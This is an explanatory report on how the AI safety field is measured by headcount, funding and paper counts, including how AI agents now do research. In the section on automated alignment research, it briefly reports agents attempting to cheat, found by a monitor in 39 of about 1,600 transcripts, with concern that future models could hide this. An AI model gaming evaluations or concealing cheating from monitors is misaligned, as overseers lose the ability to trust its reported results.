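One of McAleese's readers estimated from company headcounts and the number of machine learning papers that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, technical safety researchers are a shrinking share of all AI researchers, even if their number is growing by 26% a year. The safety field has roughly kept up if governance and advocacy staff are included.

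### How an old number stayed in use

The counts of 300 and 400 were reasonable in 2022, but people remembered the numbers better than their date. In March 2024, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked what had happened to the figure of "only 400 people", which they dated to 2020. McAleese pointed to his 2022 estimate and applied his old model's growth rate of 28% a year, which would have brought the total to about 580 by then.

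In March 2026, Olson also gave a figure of a few hundred people, but she used it differently, to count people at four companies. She opened her column by writing that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and a reader who stopped there could easily take her count as the size of the whole field. McAleese had found about three times as many people six months earlier.

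An outdated headcount causes larger errors in this field than in a stable one, because at 40% growth a year the number of people doubles in about two years. Using a headcount of 400 in 2025 would have overstated the field's neglectedness by a factor of 2.75, and using 300 today overstates it about tenfold if 80,000 Hours is right. Extrapolating McAleese's total to December 2026 gives about 1,400 people at 21% annual growth and 1,700 at 40%, using his narrow definition of who belongs to the field.

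### When AI systems do part of the work

Comparing headcounts across years also relies on the assumption that a researcher does about as much research one year as the next. This has become hard to defend because researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Headcounts leave out the work done by AI agents, and the best public figures on that work come from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson's *Coding-agent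 use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* suggests that growth has not slowed since.

Running time is a poor measure of research, however. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone. People also still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

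OpenAI published a second report in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents finish a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

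This unevenness limits how much agents can speed up a team. Suppose a safety team spends 60% of its time writing code and running experiments, and 40% choosing questions and judging results. If agents make the first part ten times as fast and leave the second part unchanged, a project takes 46% as long as before, so ten people can do the work of about 22. Even if the coding and experiments took no time, the team could do only 2.5 times as much research, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

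By the same arithmetic, a headcount can fall while the amount of research rises. If three of those ten people left, the team would be 30% smaller but would still do 50% more research than it did before the agents arrived.

### Automated alignment research

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on a safety problem called weak-to-strong supervision, where a weaker model trains a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of the company's model Claude then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or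 $22 per agent-hour.

At that price, running an agent for 2,000 hours a year would cost $44,000, and matching the hours of all 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's count would cost about $26 million. A funder could in principle double the field's research hours without hiring anyone.

But an agent's hour contributes much less than a researcher's to most of the field's work. The April problem had a numerical score that agents could check after every attempt, and many safety questions have no such score. The Decoder reported that the winning method also failed to carry over when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Anthropic concluded in its technical write-up that the main bottleneck was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them.

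A larger experiment in August gave stronger results. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. Its methods for reducing deception closed an average of 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one. Six experienced safety researchers proposed methods that closed 20%. The conditions favoured Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. Anthropic treats the experiment mainly as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

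Anthropic then gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This version had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. This experiment was closer to a safety team's real work than the April one, but the tests still measured only known failures, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive further training.

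The August results also suggest why a thousand hours of agent time may add less than the same time from separate researchers. Of the methods Claude proposed for flattery, 98% relied on one published technique. Independent people would probably have tried a wider range of ideas, which matters when researchers don't know which approach will work. Agents also need monitoring because they sometimes try to cheat. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts, and Anthropic warned that future models might hide them better.

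Each new researcher adds one to the headcount, but how AI agents affect the value of joining the field depends on the job. Someone who mainly runs experiments now competes with agents that cost $22 an hour, while someone who can devise a good test for deception may be worth more than before, because hundreds of agents can work on that test once it exists.

### The same tools speed up capabilities

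Cheap research labour would do more to reduce AI risk if safety researchers were the only ones who had it. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but it says it can't assume that safety will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own post on the growing dangers at the same time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hopes the industry will slow down.

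At Anthropic the effect on capabilities may already be large. The company counts acceleration as "dramatic" when AI makes overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might reach this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that the company had already crossed this threshold, based on an outside investigation by METR, the evaluation group where she works.

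Suppose a dangerous system and the safety method it requires would each take six years to develop without AI agents. If agents double the speed of both capabilities and safety research, the system and the method both arrive after three years. If agents double the speed of capabilities research but make safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the system arrives after three years and the method after four. In either case, the number of people in each field could stay the same.

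Safety research may gain less from agents than capabilities research, because agents do best when they can try something, get a score and try again. Capabilities researchers have plenty of scores to use, while Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The August experiment shows that some safety work lets agents work this way, so the size of the disadvantage is unclear. It may shrink if researchers build better tests.

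Access to agents also varies widely between employers. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day, or at least $1.75 million a year. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. Few charities could spend that much on each researcher. An extra person at a small safety organisation may therefore add much less research than one at a large company, although McAleese's method counts them equally.

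A better measure would add agent hours to human hours and report the totals separately for safety and capabilities. OpenAI already sorts its agents' output by the kind of work it supports, such as design, coding or analysis, but that classification doesn't separate safety from capabilities. If AI companies published the separate totals, outsiders could see whether safety's share of the total labour was rising or falling, even in a year when nobody was hired.

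## Funding totals since 2015

Funding pays for the AI agents that researchers use as well as the researchers themselves, so a funding total captures some of the work that a headcount misses. But published totals often mix pledges, commitments and spending. A pledge is a donor's stated intention to give, which they can usually withdraw. A commitment is a grant that a funder has approved, often for several years of work. Spending is the money that researchers and their employers have used. Only spending buys research, but funders mostly publish their commitments.

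### From $7 million to $1 billion

The first open grant competition in AI safety was held in 2015. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced that the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, planned to give about $7 million to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Elon Musk had promised $10 million but capped his share of this round at $6 million, and the institute kept the other $4 million for later. He also required the institute to pay out the $6 million evenly over three years. A chart of commitments therefore shows about $7 million in 2015, although Musk's part reached researchers at $2 million a year.

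Open Philanthropy paid the remaining $1.2 million because it thought Musk's money could not cover all the good proposals. That is fairly direct evidence that the field lacked money. But Open Philanthropy also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute had led it to expect, so excellent projects were scarce too.

Open Philanthropy's yearly commitments to technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the increase came from one $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the grant paid $10 million a year for three years. Without it, the 2017 total would have been $13.2 million, about double the 2016 total.

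It is also unclear how much safety research the grant paid for. OpenAI was then working mostly on making AI more capable, and Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated in 2017 that the whole field was spending about $9 million a year. That is less than one instalment of the OpenAI grant, so the estimate must have left out at least part of the grant.

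The table shows commitments by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The figures up to 2021 come from outside tallies of its grants, and the later ones come from Coefficient itself, so the categories may not match exactly.

| Year | Technical safety | Technical safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | – |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | – |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | – |
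| 2021 | $81.7 million | – |
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | over $1 billion (expected) |

Technical safety research did not necessarily shrink between 2021 and 2024. The 2021 total, for example, includes all of the $11 million that Open Philanthropy committed that year to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI for the next five years. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) acknowledges that the funder's technical team also started slowly. The team then published a detailed call for proposals and more than tripled its giving in 2025.

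The broader series in the right-hand column comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Commitments roughly doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab.

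Grants this large make the yearly total of commitments a poor guide to current research. If Redwood and Epoch spend their money evenly, the $138 million committed to them will pay for about $58 million of work in the first year. Spending could rise in 2027 even if commitments fall.

Even the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, had trouble predicting its own grants. In March 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that its AI grants might not increase dramatically that year because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money later. Within months, Coefficient Giving was on course to nearly triple those grants.

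### All the funders together

Public announcements and best guesses for nine funders suggest that philanthropic giving to AI safety will more than triple in 2026. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | first half of the year, doubled |
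| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | guess based on $130 million of early grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | midpoint of its planned range |
| Four smaller funders | 16 | 50 | plans and guesses |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 | |

Longview advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. The four smaller funders are Schmidt Sciences, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact.

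The totals count some dollars twice, because funders give to one another. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants. The funders' categories also differ. The table lists $400 million for Coefficient in 2025, based on its public grants, but Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and field-building is $351 million.

The guesses affect the total more than the overlaps do. Longview had directed about $177 million by June, and doubling that assumes the second half of the year will be like the first. The OpenAI Foundation's figure covers several kinds of work besides AI safety. If Longview directed nothing more in 2026 and only a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's money went to safety, the total would fall from about $1.8 billion to $1.4 billion, still more than double the 2025 total.

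Government money is harder to total because agencies announce budgets for different periods. The largest amounts on record are $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. Canada has provided $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation $20 million and Australia $19.7 million. These five amounts total about $309 million over several years, less than Coefficient committed in August 2026. There is some overlap here too, since $5 million of the National Science Foundation's money came from Open Philanthropy.

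Some tallies show government funding overtaking philanthropic funding around 2023, but any such lead has not lasted. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Because they expect a return, that money will tend to go to safety work that somebody will pay for.

### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic

Much larger sums may come from AI companies' shares. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. Nearly all of that went to 208 American community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*), so almost none can have paid for AI safety research.

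The OpenAI Foundation has since sped up its grantmaking. It approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and has paid out hundreds of millions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on its tax filing. But much of this money is for causes other than catastrophic AI risk. Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets alone.

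The foundation's most relevant programme here is AI resilience, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the programme was finalising more than $130 million of grants. It covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. If each area gets an equal share, about $33 million will go to model safety, or 0.02% of the foundation's assets. The foundation also expects to invest $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research in the years ahead, but most of that is still a pledge.

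Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised similar hopes. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at $79 billion, based on the share price in the last private funding round. A month later, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued it at $112 billion, based on the IPO price. The founders had not increased their pledge in the meantime. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and the timing and recipients of the donations are uncertain.

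Even if the founders keep their word, the effect on AI safety depends on how much of the money goes to it. Giving away $112 billion evenly over 20 years would come to $5.6 billion a year. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $56 million a year, about as much as Longview directed to it in 2025. If 20% did, the field would gain $1.1 billion a year, more than Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

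Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would have been worth about $50 billion at the private price. Bradley Olson of Axios (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company will own the fund outright and has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one use. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the company, so the fund may add little to outside researchers' budgets.

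Anthropic's employees are another possible source of funding. About half take part in the company's donation-matching scheme, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard cites a rough estimate that leading American AI firms could create at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all causes. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), written in September before Anthropic's listing, Stan put the next wave at $40 billion a year and noted that it depended on two listings. Coefficient Giving is planning for such a wave but says the amount and timing are unclear.

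### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, opened in February 2022 and had given an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects by August. By comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the Future Fund closed, and many recipients had to return money they had received in the previous three months.

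For most of 2022, the funding total made it look as if AI safety was quickly becoming less neglected, and people acted on that belief. One member of the community later recalled that many had left their jobs to start safety organisations. He or she guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career decisions they regretted once the money was gone, though nobody seems to have counted.

New funders replaced only part of the loss. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* found that four small grantmakers were committing a combined $8.5–9.7 million in 2023. That was at most 30% of what the Future Fund had given to AI safety in about six months. Some of the four grantmakers' money was for other causes, and it was unclear how much of it was new.

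The Future Fund's collapse probably left AI safety shorter of money than before the fund opened. Suppose a field has 100 applicants and money for 50 of them. A new fund opens, and 50 more people of similar ability join the field. When the fund closes, there are 150 applicants but still only 50 grants, so the success rate falls from a half to a third. The best rejected applicant is now probably better than before, so an extra grant does more good, even though total funding is the same as before the fund opened.

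A yearly chart hides most of this, showing 2022 as a good year because the money arrived early in the year and didn't disappear until late in the year. Counting only money that grantees had already spent would have avoided some of the error, but the count would have come too late to warn anyone about to leave a job.

Today's boom also depends on the value of a few companies, though this time Anthropic's shares trade publicly and Coefficient has been making grants for over a decade. But Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to expand partly because it expects other donors to arrive. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received now is worth more than money in two years. If the new donors don't come, the field could again have more people than it can pay.

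### Safety spending inside AI companies

The totals so far leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. A 2023 estimate put this at about $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture, with a range of $19–54 million. It was calculated by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover taxes, offices and computing.

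The same method now gives a much larger figure. The 2023 estimate used a cost of $600,000 a year for each safety employee at OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, the 373 safety staff in the Bloomberg column would cost $224 million a year. But Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. At $2 million each, the total would be $746 million. The two totals differ by $522 million, nearly as much as the nine philanthropic funders gave in 2025.

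Spending on university research is even harder to estimate. A 2023 estimate of academia's contribution from its own funding sources ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whether it included work by academics outside the effective altruism movement.

### Salaries and computing costs

A dollar also buys less safety research when costs rise. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, to run important experiments and compete with AI companies for staff. Both may be good uses of money, but neither necessarily adds people to the field. Coefficient's commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the cost of a year of research doubles in that time, the grants will pay for only about three times as much work.

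The funding total and the headcount suggest that something like this is happening. Funders expect to give $1.78 billion, and McAleese's count implies 1,400 to 1,700 people in December 2026. That is $1.0 million to $1.3 million per person, even though companies and governments already pay many of their salaries. The rest of the money must go on computing, higher pay, training programmes, future years, future hires, and people McAleese did not count.

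### One main donor, with ties to the industry

Coefficient accounts for 74% of the 2025 total in the table and 56% of the expected total for 2026. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety and about 80% of many organisations' budgets.

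When one donor is this important, the field's total can grow while particular kinds of work lose funding. Todd noted that Good Ventures had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and groups linked to the rationalist community. As a private foundation, it also can't fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety dollar it spends from Good Ventures. If that is right, money is much scarcer in some parts of the field than the total suggests.

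Dependence on one donor can also affect how an organisation behaves. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of a grantee's budget, because the grantee might then answer mainly to its funder, whose feedback could distort its work. Open Philanthropy was more comfortable with OpenAI because, unlike many of its AI safety grantees, OpenAI had other funding.

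Several of the largest donors have personal or financial ties to the companies whose products they are trying to make safer. When Open Philanthropy made its OpenAI grant, Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although a spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it. Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

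These ties may affect which research gets money, though they don't make the research worthless. Some people in the field worry that donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic will favour technical work that companies find useful over campaigns to slow AI development. Anthropic has said it won't use the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving. A billion dollars in new technical grants would not reduce the funding shortage for such campaigns.

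The ties also link the field's income to the AI industry's success. This is useful in one respect, because donors will have more to give if AI advances quickly and safety research becomes more urgent. But share prices can fall for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as higher interest rates or stronger competition, and researchers could then lose funding while the risk stayed the same.

### How crowded the field looks by money

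Measured by funding, AI safety research is no longer neglected in the absolute sense. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where a lower score means a more crowded field, the $541 million that the nine funders gave in 2025 scores about 4.5, and the $1.78 billion they expect to give in 2026 scores about 3.5. Measured by headcount, the field still scores between 5.5 and 6. The scale is based on $100,000 per staff member, but the field now has about ten times that. The lower score counts, so AI safety looks about ten times as crowded as its headcount implies.

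The total is less informative about the marginal value of a dollar. If returns to funding are logarithmic, growth in annual giving from $541 million to $1.78 billion would reduce marginal value to 30% of its 2025 level. But cumulative spending is usually a better measure than annual giving. Listed grants before 2024, Coefficient's commitments for 2024 and the nine funders' giving in 2025 add up to about $1.1 billion. Adding $1.78 billion would reduce marginal value to 39% of its level at the end of 2025. If grantees spend only half of the new money in 2026, marginal value would fall to 56% of that level. The results range from 30% to 56% even though all three assume the same curve and the same importance and difficulty of the problem.

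Where funders send new money is better evidence of marginal value. Coefficient plans to nearly triple its AI safety commitments in 2026 while also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare, which suggests that it doesn't consider AI safety saturated. The increase doesn't show whether the new grants are as good as the old ones. Coefficient says it still turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, and that staff time is the main limit on its impact.

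## Publication counts and safety's share of AI research

Budgets and headcounts measure what goes into a field. Papers are the easiest part of its output to count, and counting them also captures safety work by people who have no safety grant and don't belong to a safety organisation. Much of the leading AI research appears at annual conferences, which publish the title and abstract of every paper they accept. In 2026, two teams ran tens of thousands of these abstracts through language models to estimate how many papers were about safety.

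### Two counts from 2026

The count with the longer record covers 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine learning conferences. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: the safety of advanced AI; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety.

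Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 into almost the same four classes. The papers came from ten conferences: the same three, another on general AI, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. They found 2,182 safety papers (3.1%).

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share | Safety papers at ten conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
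| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | – | – |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

NeurIPS is the largest of the three conferences, so the 2026 total will be well above 999. ICLR and ICML together accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025. If safety's share was similar at all three conferences that year, roughly 430 of those papers were about safety, and the two conferences published more than twice as many safety papers in 2026.

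Safety's share of papers is more informative than the number of safety papers because the conferences have grown so much. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found that five leading conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, growing about 30% a year. The number of papers on a topic could grow that fast without the topic's share rising. Safety's share did rise, mostly after 2023, and roughly quadrupled in two years in both counts.

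### How much the agreement is worth

The two counts match closely, but they are not independent. Both use DeepSeek models to classify papers from titles and abstracts alone, with nearly identical class names. The three conferences they share supply 59% of the papers in the larger count. If DeepSeek's models tend to misclassify a certain kind of paper as safety research, both counts probably contain the same error.

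The two teams had different aims, which is somewhat reassuring because it makes it unlikely that both skewed their definitions towards the same growth curve. The three-conference team wanted to help set priorities within safety research. Silva and Oduro, who are critics of the field, were testing whether it deals with harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers in their data named Black communities.

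The three-conference team published the model's reasoning for every safety paper so that anyone can check it. Silva and Oduro tested their two-stage classification more formally. The first stage kept any paper that might be about safety, which left 3,172 candidates. In the second, a model dropped papers that treated safety only as a side note, leaving 2,182. They then repeated both stages on samples with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to ethics or safety at all, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central. Most papers pass the second stage, so the models would often agree on it by chance. Cohen's kappa, which accounts for this (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89 for the first decision and 0.46 for the second.

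One of the two researchers then judged the papers on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disagreements about whether the concern was central, but in only 12 of 30 from the first stage. In all 18 first-stage errors, the original model had kept a paper it should have dropped, which the second stage is meant to correct. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any errors they shared would have gone unnoticed.

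The growth rate of safety's share depends heavily on how strict the test is. The share of papers that passed the first stage grew about fourfold from 2020 to 2025, from roughly 2% to 8%, while the final share grew 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. The first-stage share was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year, and this gap changes the multiple so much because the final share was very small in 2020. Both shares rose by about six percentage points, which is a safer figure to quote than either multiple.

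In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller found that 2,874 of 102,329 papers, or 2.8%, were purely about safety. The ten-conference count gave a similar share, 3.1%, but the two teams mostly labelled different papers.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the trend because they didn't define safety in advance. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, they grouped more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences by the similarity of their text and named the groups afterwards. Safety and robustness topics had the steepest growth curves. This supports the direction of the trend, but not any particular estimate of safety's share.

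### Earlier estimates

Before language models made it practical to classify every abstract, the main estimates came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups papers into clusters based on who cites whom. They searched for terms such as "adversarial example" and "reward learning", and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of their terms. After reading titles and then a sample of abstracts, they kept eight clusters containing 15,197 papers in total, or 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in AI clusters generally.

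This method finds relevant papers whatever words they use. But about 40% of the papers were in clusters on robustness, mostly about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. In a typical example, tiny changes to a photo of a school bus make an image classifier label it an ostrich. The ten-conference count would treat most such work on image classifiers as reliability research.

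Searching by keyword alone gives a far higher figure. Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, searched for 13 terms from a US government framework on AI risk, including "safety", "bias" and "reliable". They found 322,209 papers, or 14% of AI research. Many had nothing to do with making AI trustworthy. For example, a paper on using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets could match "safety". Toney and Probasco knew this and used the search only to find 18 clusters of papers worth reading.

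CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier to identify safety research, using articles that staff had labelled by hand. ETO defined safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are intended to do with few harmful side effects, including work on explainability, robustness and bias. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles were published from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Annual output of safety research roughly quadrupled over those years, but its share stayed at about 2% because the rest of AI research grew too.

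The latest data imply a slightly higher share. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 and says they are 21% of all AI safety articles, so there must be about 56,000 in total. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up about 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be nearly 3%.

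| Estimate | Years | Safety papers | Share of AI papers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya, citation clusters | to about 2021 | 15,197 | 0.8% |
| Toney and Probasco, keywords | 2010–2021 | 322,209 | 14% |
| ETO, trained classifier | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | nearly 3% |
| Silva and Oduro, language model | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Three-conference count, language model | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

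ETO's share is close to Silva and Oduro's only by coincidence. Because ETO defines safety broadly, it counts about 26 times as many safety papers, but it also counts about 29 times as many AI papers overall, including a huge number that apply AI to other fields.

The broad definition also obscured changes in research on advanced systems, which matter most here. Research on robustness, bias and explainability was already common in 2018, so the total barely reflected changes in the much smaller literature on advanced systems. A funder who relied on ETO's data to the end of 2023 would have seen safety's share stay at 2%, but the narrower counts more than doubled the following year.

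### Labels that move

What researchers call safety changes over time, so a count can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the amount of useful work. The clearest example is training models from human feedback, which began partly as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Toner and Acharya included the related field of reward learning in their count, but thought it fit awkwardly because much of the work aimed to make robots respond better to individual users.

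Companies then began training most chatbots with human feedback. A keyword search of preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, finds 25 papers on this and closely related methods from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Xue and colleagues list "preference alignment" as a language-model topic alongside reasoning and handling long texts.

Anyone counting safety papers has to decide how much of this work to include. The 1,777 preprints outnumber all the safety papers at ten conferences in 2025, so including every one would make the field look far more crowded, even though many of them are about making products more helpful. Leaving them all out would drop a method from the count of safety research because it succeeded. Either way, the count doesn't show whether the remaining safety problems need more people.

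Labels can also change in the other direction. Silva and Oduro class attacks on image classifiers as reliability research but attacks on large language models as safety research. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would have started to count as a safety researcher without changing specialism. The rule is reasonable because a chatbot that can explain how to make a weapon is more dangerous than a program that misidentifies a bus, but it means that some of safety's growth comes from the general move to language models. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year on language models through 2022 and 3,720 in 2025, at least an 11-fold rise. Safety papers at the three conferences rose about 15-fold over the same period.

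A keyword count will also fall if researchers stop using the word "safety", even if they carry on with the same work. Two government bodies dropped the word from their names in 2025, when the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Safety papers that measure capability

A paper can report progress in safety when the model has only become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this could happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each safety benchmark, they then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking by safety score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend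 to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
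| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from them. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the same study, says around half of the benchmarks examined had a high correlation. A company could train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and present the result as a safety advance.

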